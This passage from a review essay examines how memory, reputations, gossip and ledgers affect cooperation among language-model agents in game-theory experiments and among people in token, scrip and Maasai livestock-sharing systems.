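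The 47.4 per cent figure probably isn't the agent's rate of helping in a world without records. If it were, this result would show displacement. Agents with no history in view were still told, as usual, that the other player would see their choice in later rounds and that another round was 99 per cent likely. They could not see their partner's record, but they had every reason to think they were making one of their own, and even a selfish agent might cooperate under those conditions.

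*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies. The rates in the zero column are unconditional in this narrow sense, because an agent can't respond to history it can't see, but its choices can still be strategic. According to a footnote, the 500 rounds without history amount to separate one-off games, so the published margins for that column describe variation between rounds, not between runs as in the other columns.

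The partner was also a copy of the agent, and its behaviour changed with the length of the history, so the average does not show how the agent would treat a partner with a good, bad or blank record. Because the network never changed, any displacement of unconditional cooperation would last only as long as the record stayed in the agent's context.

The runs without written reasoning are a better test because there was more cooperation to lose. With no history, agents cooperated at least 90 per cent of the time in 12 of the 28 settings, compared with one when they reasoned first. In ten of those 12 settings, they cooperated as much or more with 80 rounds in view. Both exceptions involved Llama-4-Scout, which fell from 100 to 70 per cent in public goods and from 100 to 67 in the traveller's dilemma. GPT-OSS-20B started just below that group in the prisoner's dilemma, at 87 per cent, and dropped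 to 25, the largest fall from the no-history level in the experiment. These cases suggest displacement, but the problem with the instructions affects them too, and most models that started high did not behave this way.

### People with limited memories

Liu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on people, reported in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In groups of eight, 368 students played at least 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Partners were anonymous and changed at random after every round, so players couldn't keep track of them. Instead, a computer showed each player the last zero to four encounters with their current partner.

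Cooperation began at about 50 per cent in every group. It fell to about 10 per cent among people who saw no history, while among those who saw some it dipped and then recovered to more than 50 per cent. Over the second half of the game, people who saw two encounters cooperated most, at about 60 per cent, which was significantly more than those who saw none or four.

Between 70 and 80 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators. The formula that Ma and colleagues fitted to the results shows how more memory can both help and harm. If a partner cooperated in n of the last L encounters, a conditional cooperator cooperates with probability

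(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where α is about 0.097 and σ about 0.30. The second factor is the chance of not cheating a partner who has always cooperated, and it rises with L. The first is the effect of past refusals, and it gets harsher with L even if the share of refusals stays the same. When L goes from two to four, the chance of cooperating with a perfect partner rises from 91 to 99 per cent, but with a partner who refused half the time it falls from 80 to 76. Longer good records make people more reliable, and longer mixed records make them less forgiving. The invented histories in the trust game had a similar effect on language models.

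The parallel has limits. Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people with very long memories hold grudges, but the longest memory it tested was four encounters. Its results also look less like displacement than GPT-OSS-20B's do, because people cooperated much more with any amount of history than with none.

In theory, more memory can help cooperation. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* finds more cooperation when players remember all their past payoffs, but in that model memory affects how players choose a new strategy, not how they judge a partner.

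### Unforgiving play over ten rounds

A language model can stop cooperating after a single defection even without a long memory. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated afterwards. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Changing the order and names of the options or replacing points with dollars made little difference. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reported a similar result over five rounds. A GPT model prompted to be fair almost always cooperated at first, but after cooperating with a partner that defected, it cooperated in the next round only about 2 per cent of the time. In Lu and colleagues' sequential game, GPT-4o also cooperated after a defection about 2 per cent of the time.

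This may not be resentment, or even a reaction to the record. Akata and colleagues' game had a known number of rounds, so a selfish player should defect throughout. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It may have been exploiting a partner it expected to keep cooperating.

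But GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, even though the history was unchanged. A sentence about how to interpret a refusal had the same effect as a short memory in Liu and colleagues' experiment, without deleting anything. Designers who need complete records for other reasons may find this more practical than limiting an agent's memory.

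### Evidence from other models

Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times, on open models that were well behind the best available in 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on the strongest commercial models. The closest study of a commercial model is Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki's *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026). They put 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space, where the agents could move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. The payoffs were those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one point subtracted from each payoff, so two agents that both defected each lost a point, while an agent with no neighbours lost nothing. Each agent saw its last zero to three encounters with each neighbour. In one version, the agents also had made-up personality scores.

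| Past encounters in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation, with personalities** | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| **Cooperation, without personalities** | 96% | 83% | 75% | 51% |

Here, unlike in most of Liu and colleagues' settings, cooperation started high and a little memory reduced it. The decline was much gentler when agents had no personalities, which suggests that a minority of suspicious or disagreeable agents set off much of it. When agents had personalities and could see three encounters, the population scattered, and the average agent had 2.5 neighbours instead of 17.6.

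This looks more like displacement than anything in *The Memory Curse*, but even the agents without memory had a record, because they could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating. The experiment therefore compares that public fact alone with the same fact plus a private history. Like Ren and colleagues' agents, the agents in this experiment chose one action for all their neighbours at once, so some of the lost help would probably have gone to neighbours that had done nothing wrong.

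Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of what agents wrote about the past. The tone was clearly positive without memory but negative when agents remembered three encounters, and the same shift appeared in the first 30 steps. They take this as a sign that the negative reading of memories comes from the model itself. But half the agents were set to defect at the start, so even the earliest histories contained many real refusals.

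Research on newer models has not varied the length of the history in this way. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* changed the history's format in ten-round games, for example from a table to a narrative. The changes shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 percentage points and had no significant effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.2. The layout of a record therefore seems to matter less than its contents, at least in short games.

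The differences between models are much larger. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation (2026)* tested 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the full history always visible to them. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated until the ninth round and defected in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and sometimes kept cooperating after its partner defected. Because the games lasted only ten rounds, they cannot show whether Claude would still do this with 80 rounds of refusals in view.

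## Language-model agents with reputations and gossip

A reputation can help an agent judge a partner it has never met, which its own memory cannot do. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared reputations with three other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They used the same four games as *The Memory Curse* and told every agent to maximise its own total points. Five of the six agents ran on models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The sixth ran on GPT-4o, from May 2024.

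In the baseline, agents played each game once, with no record. Under repetition, the same agents kept playing together, with an 80 per cent chance of another round, and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met new partners every round and saw each partner's last three rounds. In a deeper version, they also saw the earlier play of the agents each partner had faced in those rounds. Under mediation, agents could delegate their choice to a mediator with a published plan, for example to cooperate if everyone delegated and to defect otherwise. Under contracts, agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

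| | Score | Score after selection | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 10% | 3% |
| **Partners' histories** | 0.32 | – | 41% | 17% |
| **Deeper histories** | 0.23 | – | 36% | 10% |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 | 77% | 33% |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 83% | 47% |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 84% | 88% |

The score is an average over all four games and runs from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The cooperation rates follow from the average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the partner two, so the average payoff is 1 plus the rate of cooperation.

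In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, whereas agents have to interpret a history and had no shared norm for doing so. Deeper histories are closer to perfect bookkeeping, but they produced less cooperation than shallow ones, perhaps because they were harder to read.

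A contract can also make it worthwhile to cooperate with everyone, which a reputation usually can't. Suppose each player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma collects 2 points from the partner. Whatever the partner does, cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. A selfish agent should therefore cooperate with partners whose reputations are good, bad or blank, but only while the contract is in force.

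Contracts did not protect every agent that cooperated. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. But its average varied widely between repetitions, so a few bad agreements may explain the low score.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by giving the six models equal shares of a population and letting those with higher payoffs spread. With no mechanism, and so no records, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated and the only one that came close to being an unconditional helper. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised cooperation almost to the maximum. They could not run this simulation for reputations, because agents changed partners every round, which left no separate result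 for each pairing of models. CoopEval therefore does not test whether reputations select against unconditional helpers.

### Blank records and recent defectors

CoopEval provides evidence for the conditioning claim. Agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. The agents were also less cooperative towards partners that had just cooperated than towards partners with no history, which is unexpected if they were reciprocating cooperation.

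The agents did not mention reciprocity in their written reasoning when they used reputations. In 58 per cent of cases they expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, so their refusals may have been motivated more by caution than by a wish to punish.

The comparison between cooperators and newcomers has a serious confound, because a partner had no history only in the first round, when the agent had no history either. When an agent later met a partner that had just cooperated, its prompt might also have included encounters with other partners that had failed to cooperate. Cooperation may therefore have declined over the rounds regardless of the partner's record. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by introducing a newcomer in round ten, which is also the newcomer's situation in the opening example.

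The agents did not always treat newcomers generously either. In the first round of the reputation games, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

A decline over time might also explain why agents with reputations cooperated less when future rounds were more likely, although in theory a longer future should encourage cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' histories, the cooperation rate was 54 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.7, 41 per cent at 0.8, and 32 per cent at 0.9.

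But Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds and weighted each one by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. The first round therefore counts for about 30 per cent of the average when the continuation probability is 0.7, and 13 per cent when it is 0.9. If agents cooperate most in the first round, the average falls as the probability rises, even if the agents ignore it.

### GPT-4o as a test of displacement

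In CoopEval, only GPT-4o showed much baseline cooperation that a record could displace. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about 20 per cent of the time. This baseline is cleaner than the one in *The Memory Curse*, where agents who saw no history still knew that others would see their choices later.

GPT-4o certainly benefited from reputations. Its average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.72 points, the lowest of the six, to 1.58 with partners' histories and 1.59 with deeper ones, the highest in both cases. This does not tell us whether it helped more or less often, because a player's payoff is

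1 − (its own rate of helping) + 2 × (its partners' rate of helping it).

With partners' histories, GPT-4o's own rate of helping must therefore have been twice its partners' rate minus 58 percentage points. The payoffs are compatible with either a large fall in its rate or no change. If its partners helped it 41 per cent of the time, the average for all agents, it helped 24 per cent of the time, about half its baseline rate. If they helped it 54 per cent of the time, it helped 50 per cent of the time and its overall rate didn't change.

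The reaction to recent defectors is more informative. If the range of 80 to 100 per cent defection includes GPT-4o, it helped these partners at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time when it knew nothing about its partner. Bad records would then have displaced cooperation with the partners who had them, regardless of how GPT-4o's overall rate of cooperation changed.

It is less clear that the record would have displaced goodwill, because some of GPT-4o's baseline help may have been a poor attempt to follow the instruction to maximise its points. The model sometimes recognised that defecting was the best choice and still submitted random probabilities to "stay unpredictable". In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt set no goal, GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time. Repeating CoopEval's reputation games with that prompt would be a better test,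 because the model would help more at baseline and there would be less doubt about why.

### Gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents describe each other's conduct in their own words. Their system, ALIGN, pairs agents at random in a donation game and never repeats a pair. After the donor helps or refuses, the recipient posts a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read everything other agents have posted about a recipient. The prompts tell agents to pursue their own long-term interest in a game with no fixed end.

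| Model | Helping without gossip | Helping with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning** | 0% | 94% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, so they had no cooperation for gossip to displace. The other two also helped much more with gossip than without it. The helping rates for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied considerably across the five runs, and each agent was a donor only four times per run, but the overall increase is too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

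The extra help was conditional. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused and never posted anything, the others helped it less as its refusals accumulated. For GPT-4o mini, this would count as displacement only if its help for the known defector fell below 36 per cent, its level without gossip. The average of 99 per cent is little evidence on this point because it comes from a population of helpers.

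In another test, two agents tried to exploit the helpers by always refusing to help, praising each other and spreading false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

Gossip increased helping even in games where self-interest gave agents no reason to help. When a game has a known last round, selfish players should refuse in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In these games, agents hardly ever helped without gossip. With gossip, the reasoning models still mostly refused, but some other models helped often. If the gossip gave them no financial reason to help, this fits Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's definition of crowding in. Alternatively, these models may have responded to the reputation system but failed to account for the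 known last round.

Gossip also had less effect when it was reduced to a score. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could post only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Even after Zhu and colleagues told the agents that 1 was positive, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. The written messages showed what others approved of as well as what the donor had done. This may be part of why gossip worked better than the histories in CoopEval, although the two studies also used different models and games.

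In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents generally cooperated more when later rewards counted for more, as theory predicts, whereas CoopEval found the opposite. Zhu and colleagues' cooperation rate gives every round equal weight, which is another reason to suspect that CoopEval's result comes partly from its weighting.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is one of two earlier projects on reputation among language models. Its models played the donation game with information about the recipient's conduct in the previous round and about partners further back. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, each model met only copies of itself, so the study cannot show whether a generous model would survive among less generous ones. The game also had a known end, so in theory selfish agents would never have donated.

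Zhu and colleagues report that RepuNet (2025), a reputation system for language-model agents, included altruists from the start. It is therefore a more promising place to look for displacement of unconditional cooperation than a population that starts out entirely selfish. Detecting that displacement requires knowing whether the altruists kept helping partners with bad reputations, which the overall level of cooperation cannot show.

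### Experts who care about their customers

Some agents' prompts give them a reason to help. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for expert services, such as medical or legal advice, in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Four experts and four customers, all running GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each customer had a small or a big problem. The cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and fixed only small problems, while the thorough one cost $6 and fixed both. The expert could use the cheap treatment on a big problem, or charge for the thorough treatment after giving the cheap one.

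Experts with no stated goal, and those prompted to maximise their own payoff, cheated at almost every opportunity. Experts prompted to care about fairness or the total payoff rarely cheated. Those prompted to care about the total payoff also charged very little. As a group they lost an average of $60 over the 16 rounds, while their customers gained $405. They were helpers in the sense that matters here, although a business could not sustain such losses for long.

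Erlei and Meub then varied whether customers could recognise individual experts from one round to the next. They call this reputation, but here it counts as memory, because customers learned only from their own dealings with an expert. The comparison also tests a different side of bookkeeping, namely whether recording an expert's own conduct weakens its existing concern for the customer.

There was little sign that recognition crowded out cooperation. When customers could recognise them, experts who cared about the total payoff planned to under-treat about 7 percentage points less often and to overcharge about 12 points less often. Among experts who cared about fairness, recognition had no clear effect on either behaviour. However, both groups more often gave the thorough treatment for a small problem, by about 11 and 22 points respectively. This wastes money but still solves the customer's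 problem.

Letting customers identify the experts did little to restrain the selfish ones. Their customers earned $55 over the 16 rounds with identification and $160 without it. Customers of experts with no stated goal earned more with identification, $184 compared with $103. Customers mostly chose by price and did not punish experts who had cheated them, so a bad record had few consequences.

Simulated people also gave more when others could see their contributions in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which had GPT-4o mini play the members of a group in a public goods game. Real people do the same in the laboratory, though the simulations often exaggerated the size of effects found in people. The model was imitating human beings, and it may have learned from its training data that people give more when others are watching.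 The result is evidence against the idea that being observed generally reduces giving, but contributions to a common pool cannot show how an agent treats a particular partner with a bad record.

### Language models as judges of reputation

Language models can also assign the reputations, and the choice of who assigns them affects how much an unconditional helper can lose. Of the four updating rules, only stern judging gives an agent a better reputation for refusing to help a disreputable partner than for helping one.

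In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient. Each description included the model's earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to rate the donor as good or bad. Almost all the models rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad recipient as good. They differed mainly on refusing a bad recipient, which put most of them between scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing.

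With judges like these, an unconditional helper keeps its good reputation, so the record gives it little reason to become more selective. Several models rated such helpers less favorably. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed scoring with shunning, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule when the recipient was bad, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. If a platform used one of these models to rate agents, a helper could lose its good reputation by helping a bad recipient.

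Pires and colleagues put these judgements into a model of a population whose members could help everyone, nobody or only people in good standing. When help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, and everyone shared the same opinions, about 96 per cent of interactions were cooperative under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing and 51 per cent under scoring. When people judged privately, the strict norm of Llama 3.3 70B led to almost no cooperation, while norms close to scoring produced a moderate amount. The most forgiving judges produced less cooperation than stricter ones when reputations were public, but lost less of it when opinions differed.

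The judges' bookkeeping was also imperfect. Nearly all of them changed some ratings depending on the gender or cultural background that people's names suggested, and the setting of the story affected ratings even more. The same act could give an agent a good record in one setting and a bad one in another.

Wei and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges in groups of three. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection almost regardless of anyone's reputation, as scoring does. When the prompt explained that refusal can protect cooperation, they approved more often of refusing to cooperate with two bad partners. They still seldom approved of refusal when only one partner was bad, even though the most stable strategies in the paper's theory require it in that case.

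Wei and colleagues call such judges "overly forgiving", but they forgive only people who help, and they give a bad name to anyone who refuses to cooperate with a known defector. As in the theory of scoring, this favours unconditional helpers over discriminators, at least for a time. A platform that relied on such judges might have the opposite problem from crowding out, because its records would reward agents for helping even those who never help in return.

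## Ledgers of favours, money and giving by need

A ledger of favours can also reward people for helping those who never help in return, because every favour earns credit, whoever receives it. Money is also a kind of ledger, since each payment moves credit from the person helped to the helper. But a penniless stranger cannot pay, so someone who helps one gets no credit.

### Money as a substitute for memory

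In 1998 the economist Narayana Kocherlakota argued that money is a crude substitute for a public record, and that a society with a good enough record would not need money. Suppose strangers take turns needing help, and whoever helps receives a token that buys help later. Someone who holds a token has presumably helped somebody. If people could look up what others had done, they could help exactly those who would have held a token, and every exchange would go ahead without tokens. A record could also show whether someone had no tokens because they had refused to help or because they had been unlucky.

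This argument is only about what people could do with a record. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Money is more than memory*, tested it on students in anonymous groups of eight. In each round, a computer randomly paired four producers with four consumers, and everyone switched roles in the next round. If the producer helped, the consumer earned 20 points and the producer nothing. If the producer refused, the producer earned 6 and the consumer 4. In donation-game terms, c was 6 and b was 16. The students played five games, each lasting at least 20 rounds. From round 20 on, each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another.

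Groups without a ledger could still sustain cooperation in theory, because 75 per cent is well above c/b (37.5 per cent) and everyone learned after each round whether all four pairs had ended the same way. If everyone stopped helping as soon as anyone refused, no one would gain by refusing.

Other groups had a public balance, which started at 1 for consumers and 0 for producers. Each act of help automatically raised the producer's balance by one and lowered the consumer's by one, and balances had no lower limit. A third set of groups had four tokens, one for each of the first consumers. A consumer could offer a token in return for help but could not borrow or create one, and producers could still help without receiving a token.

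Bigoni and colleagues showed players only whether their partner's balance or number of tokens was positive, hiding the exact figure so that players could not recognise one another. The balance was therefore far from perfect bookkeeping, since a player at 0 looked the same as a free rider at −10.

The table shows how often producers helped in the last of the five games. The experienced players had taken part in an earlier session with the same rules, and each figure for them comes from a single session of 24 people.

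| | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| **No ledger** | 47% | 29% |
| **Public balance** | 60% | 55% |
| **Tokens** | 72% | 95% |
| **Tokens and public balance** | 62% | 86% |

Both ledgers increased cooperation, but tokens increased it more than the balance did. When people had both, they traded tokens and ignored the balance, which is the opposite of what Kocherlakota's argument suggests.

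### Credit for helping free riders

With either ledger, players could follow the rule that a producer with no credit helps a consumer who has some. If everyone did so, producers would always have 0 and consumers 1. Players in the token groups held 0 or 1 tokens 94 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent of balances in the balance groups were 0 or 1. Helpers in the balance groups built up credit they did not need, while free riders ran large deficits and kept receiving help.

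The players who helped least earned the most when there was no ledger. They also earned the most with the public balance, but by a smaller margin. With tokens they earned the least, and they made up 8 per cent of players, compared with 28 per cent without a ledger.

The two ledgers differ in whether a producer gains by helping a consumer who has no credit. With the balance, the producer's own balance rises, just as scoring gives a good reputation to anyone who helps, whatever the recipient has done. With tokens, the producer gains nothing, because the consumer cannot pay. Tokens are closer to simple standing, under which helping a disreputable partner does no more for the helper's reputation than refusing. As in the theory of reputation, the system that credits all help is better for both unconditional helpers and free riders.

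Help depended on the partner's record under both systems, but much less in the balance groups. In the token groups, producers without credit were about 44 percentage points more likely to help a consumer who had credit than one who did not. In the balance groups, the difference was about 10 points.

Bigoni and colleagues also estimated how many players regularly helped consumers without credit. They counted every player whose choices were statistically compatible with helping such consumers at least 75 per cent of the time, which came to 22 per cent of players in the token groups and 45 per cent in the balance groups. The count is generous because it can include players whose true rate of helping was below 75 per cent, and some of those counted may have helped only to increase their own balance.

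If too many players do this, free riding pays. Suppose a share p of producers help consumers who have no credit. A producer who refuses saves 6 points now, but may go without help worth 16 points in the next round, if there is one. Refusing does not pay as long as

0.75 × 16 × (1 − p) ≥ 6,

so p can be at most one half. In general the limit is 1 − c/(wb), where w is the chance of another round, the same as the limit on how often generous tit-for-tat can forgive. The estimate of 45 per cent is just under one half, so free help brought the exchange of favours close to breaking down in the balance groups but does not fully explain why it failed.

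To test whether the scarcity of tokens mattered, Bigoni and colleagues ran two sessions in which a consumer without a token could create one. Cooperation in these sessions was even lower than with the public balance. This is good evidence that tokens worked because free riders could run out of them, not because people are used to paying for things.

### Help for people who could not pay

Tokens raised cooperation only after people had learned to trade them. In the first game, producers helped about 15 percentage points less often with tokens than without a ledger, after Bigoni and colleagues adjusted for differences between players. This drop was significant only at the 10 per cent level. With the public balance, the drop was 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Bigoni and colleagues report that cooperation also started lower with tokens in their 2013 experiment. The early drop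 may reflect confusion about a more complicated game, so it is weak evidence that tokens displaced a willingness to help.

How people treated a partner with nothing to offer is more informative. In *Money and Trust among Strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013), 448 students played a similar game in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 32. Without tokens, producers helped 45.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the four group sizes. In groups with tokens, producers helped consumers who had run out of them only 13.9 per cent of the time. Producers faced the same choice with the same payoffs in both cases, so this is strong evidence for the displacement claim.

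Some of these consumers had no tokens because they had refused to help, but others had been unlucky, and producers could not tell which. Roles were random, so someone might be a consumer several times in a row and spend all their tokens.

*Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reviews the team's experiments and gives the 2013 results by group size. The rates for tokens count only encounters in which the consumer had a token.

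| Players in the group | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tokens** | 71% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| **Tokens, when the consumer had one** | 54% | 55% | 48% | 52% |

This comparison overstates the benefit of tokens because it leaves out consumers who had run out of them. In groups of four, consumers had no token in 39.5 per cent of encounters. If producers helped these consumers at the average rate of 13.9 per cent, the overall rate of helping in those groups was about 39 per cent, ten points below the rate without tokens. If the same proportions hold in larger groups, tokens made almost no difference in groups of eight and raised helping from 29 to 37 per cent in groups of 32, where cooperation without tokens was lowest.

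The drop in free help could reflect a change in incentives rather than a loss of generosity. In a group without tokens, helping a stranger may keep everyone's cooperation going, and the helper benefits from that later. Once others help only in exchange for tokens, a gift no longer has this effect, so even a selfish player might help strangers in a group without tokens and refuse them in a group like this. The experimenters never took the tokens away, so nobody knows whether players would have gone back to giving freely.

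The same three economists ran all these experiments. *Partners or Strangers?* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2019) mentions that Duffy and Puzzello's related result, that money also improved coordination, failed to replicate.

### Too many tokens and too many free helpers

The largest loss of cooperation occurred when tokens were plentiful. For their review, Bigoni and colleagues gave 48 students five tokens each, ten times the usual supply. Players could expect the game to end before they ran out of tokens, so they had little reason to earn more. By the last game, producers helped only 14.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent in groups that had never had tokens. The students could have ignored the tokens and cooperated as well as those groups did. A ledger that doesn't work can therefore reduce cooperation far below the level people reach without one.

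Computer scientists have studied the same problem in online systems where users earn an artificial currency, or scrip, by doing things for one another. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007) found that adding scrip makes users better off up to a point. Beyond that point, users have so much scrip that nobody will work for more, and the system crashes. A babysitting co-operative made famous by the economist Paul Krugman crashed this way after it gave every couple extra coupons.

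Kash and colleagues found that too many altruists, who work without payment, can also crash a scrip system, although a few may make users better off. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, the same researchers model users who volunteer for work only while they have less than a certain amount of scrip. The more help such users can get free, the less scrip they need, and the sooner they stop working.

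A simplified version of this argument uses the condition under which players in the students' game gain nothing by refusing. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and a share p of users are altruists. A token is worth earning if 0.9 × 3 × (1 − p) is at least 1, which means p can be at most about 63 per cent. If 60 per cent of users are altruists, the others still work for tokens, and nearly every request gets an answer. If 65 per cent are altruists, the others stop working, and about 35 per cent of requests go unanswered. Adding altruists beyond that point increases help again, until everyone is an altruist and tokens are unnecessary.

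Here unconditional help weakens the incentive that the ledger provides, which is the reverse of crowding out. Adding a few unconditionally helpful agents to a market for favours may therefore reduce the total amount of help, even though those agents remain as willing to help as before.

### Two Maasai systems

People can also share without keeping accounts. Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania have partnerships called *osotua* ("umbilical cord"), in which a herder in need asks for livestock and the partner gives it without creating a debt. They also have *esile*, or debt, which the recipient must repay. Osotua giving is based on need, similar to the communal relationships that Clark and Mills described.

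*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems by simulating pairs of herders. Each herder starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64 to support a household. Herds grow by an average of 3.4 per cent a year but sometimes lose many animals to drought or disease. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) uses the same basic model, with a 10 per cent chance of a loss each year and an average loss of 30 per cent. A herder who stays below 64 animals for two years in a row drops out.

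Under both systems, herders ask for help only when their herd falls below 64 animals, and givers never take their own herd below 64 to help. With need-based giving, the partner gives the missing animals if the partner can spare them. Under the debt system, the recipient repays as soon as the herd is large enough, and the partner lends nothing more until then. The partner also limits the size of the loan, and stops lending for good if a debt remains unpaid for too long.

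Suppose one herder has 80 animals and the partner has 120. A drought kills 30 per cent of the first herd, leaving 56. Without help, normal growth would bring the herd only to about 58 the next year, and the herder would drop out. Under either system the partner hands over 8 animals, so the two herds have 64 and 112.

Two years later, the first herd has grown normally to about 68, still too small to repay 8 animals without falling below 64. Then disease kills another 30 per cent and leaves 48. Under need-based giving, the partner, now with about 120 animals, gives 16 more, and both herders continue. Under debt, the partner refuses because the first loan is still outstanding, and the first herder drops out a year later. The partner then has no one who could help in a future drought.

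In this example, bad luck rather than bad conduct leads the ledger to block help that the partner could easily have given. Aktipis and colleagues found that herds survived longest with need-based giving, followed by debt and then no sharing. Need-based giving beat debt at every level of risk except the extremes, where everyone or nobody survived. Its advantage over debt was greatest when herders lost 20 to 30 per cent of their animals at a time, or when the yearly chance of a loss was 5 to 10 per cent. Need-based giving also produced less inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for debt and 0.58 for no sharing (0 means that everyone has the same wealth).

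Need-based giving did better than debt-based giving only if herders gave at least 80 per cent of the times a partner asked and they had enough to spare. Below that rate, neither system consistently did better than no sharing.

Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021), in *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, extended the comparison to networks of 30 to 100 households over 100 years. They varied the chance that a disaster would strike all households at once, and tried three kinds of network: regular networks, where every household has the same number of partners; small-world networks, where some partnerships reach across the network; and hub networks, where a few households have many partners. The table shows how often at least 5 per cent more herds survived under need-based giving than under debt.

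| Chance that a disaster strikes everyone | Regular | Small-world | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0–20%** | 58% | 50% | 17% |
| **30–40%** | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| **50%** | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| **60%** | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| **70% or more** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When disasters strike everyone at once, nobody has animals to spare, so the rule for sharing them hardly matters. Even in favourable conditions, need-based sharing often had only a modest advantage. In small-world networks of 30 households with a 10 per cent chance of a shared disaster, a randomly chosen need-based run had about a 55 per cent chance of doing better than a debt-based one, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Debt-based sharing never had a statistically meaningful advantage. Campennì and colleagues attribute this to debt-based herders cutting ties with partners who might have helped them later.

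### Greedy requests and stingy refusals

Herders can cheat at need-based giving by asking for animals they don't need or by refusing to give when asked. Lightner and colleagues added both kinds of cheating to the model. Greedy requests did almost no harm as long as herders in real need still asked for help. The animals stayed within the partnership, and the greedy herder could still give them back when the other one needed them. Refusals did much more harm, especially in larger groups. When refusals were frequent, only about a quarter of herders survived for 50 years.

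All the herders in a simulated group cheated at the same rate, so these results show what a group loses if everyone in it is stingy, but not whether one stingy herder would do worse than generous partners. Cronk and Aktipis, who worked on the earlier models, concede in *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* (2016) that a single refusal may do the refuser little harm. The refuser keeps the animals and probably has other partners to turn to.

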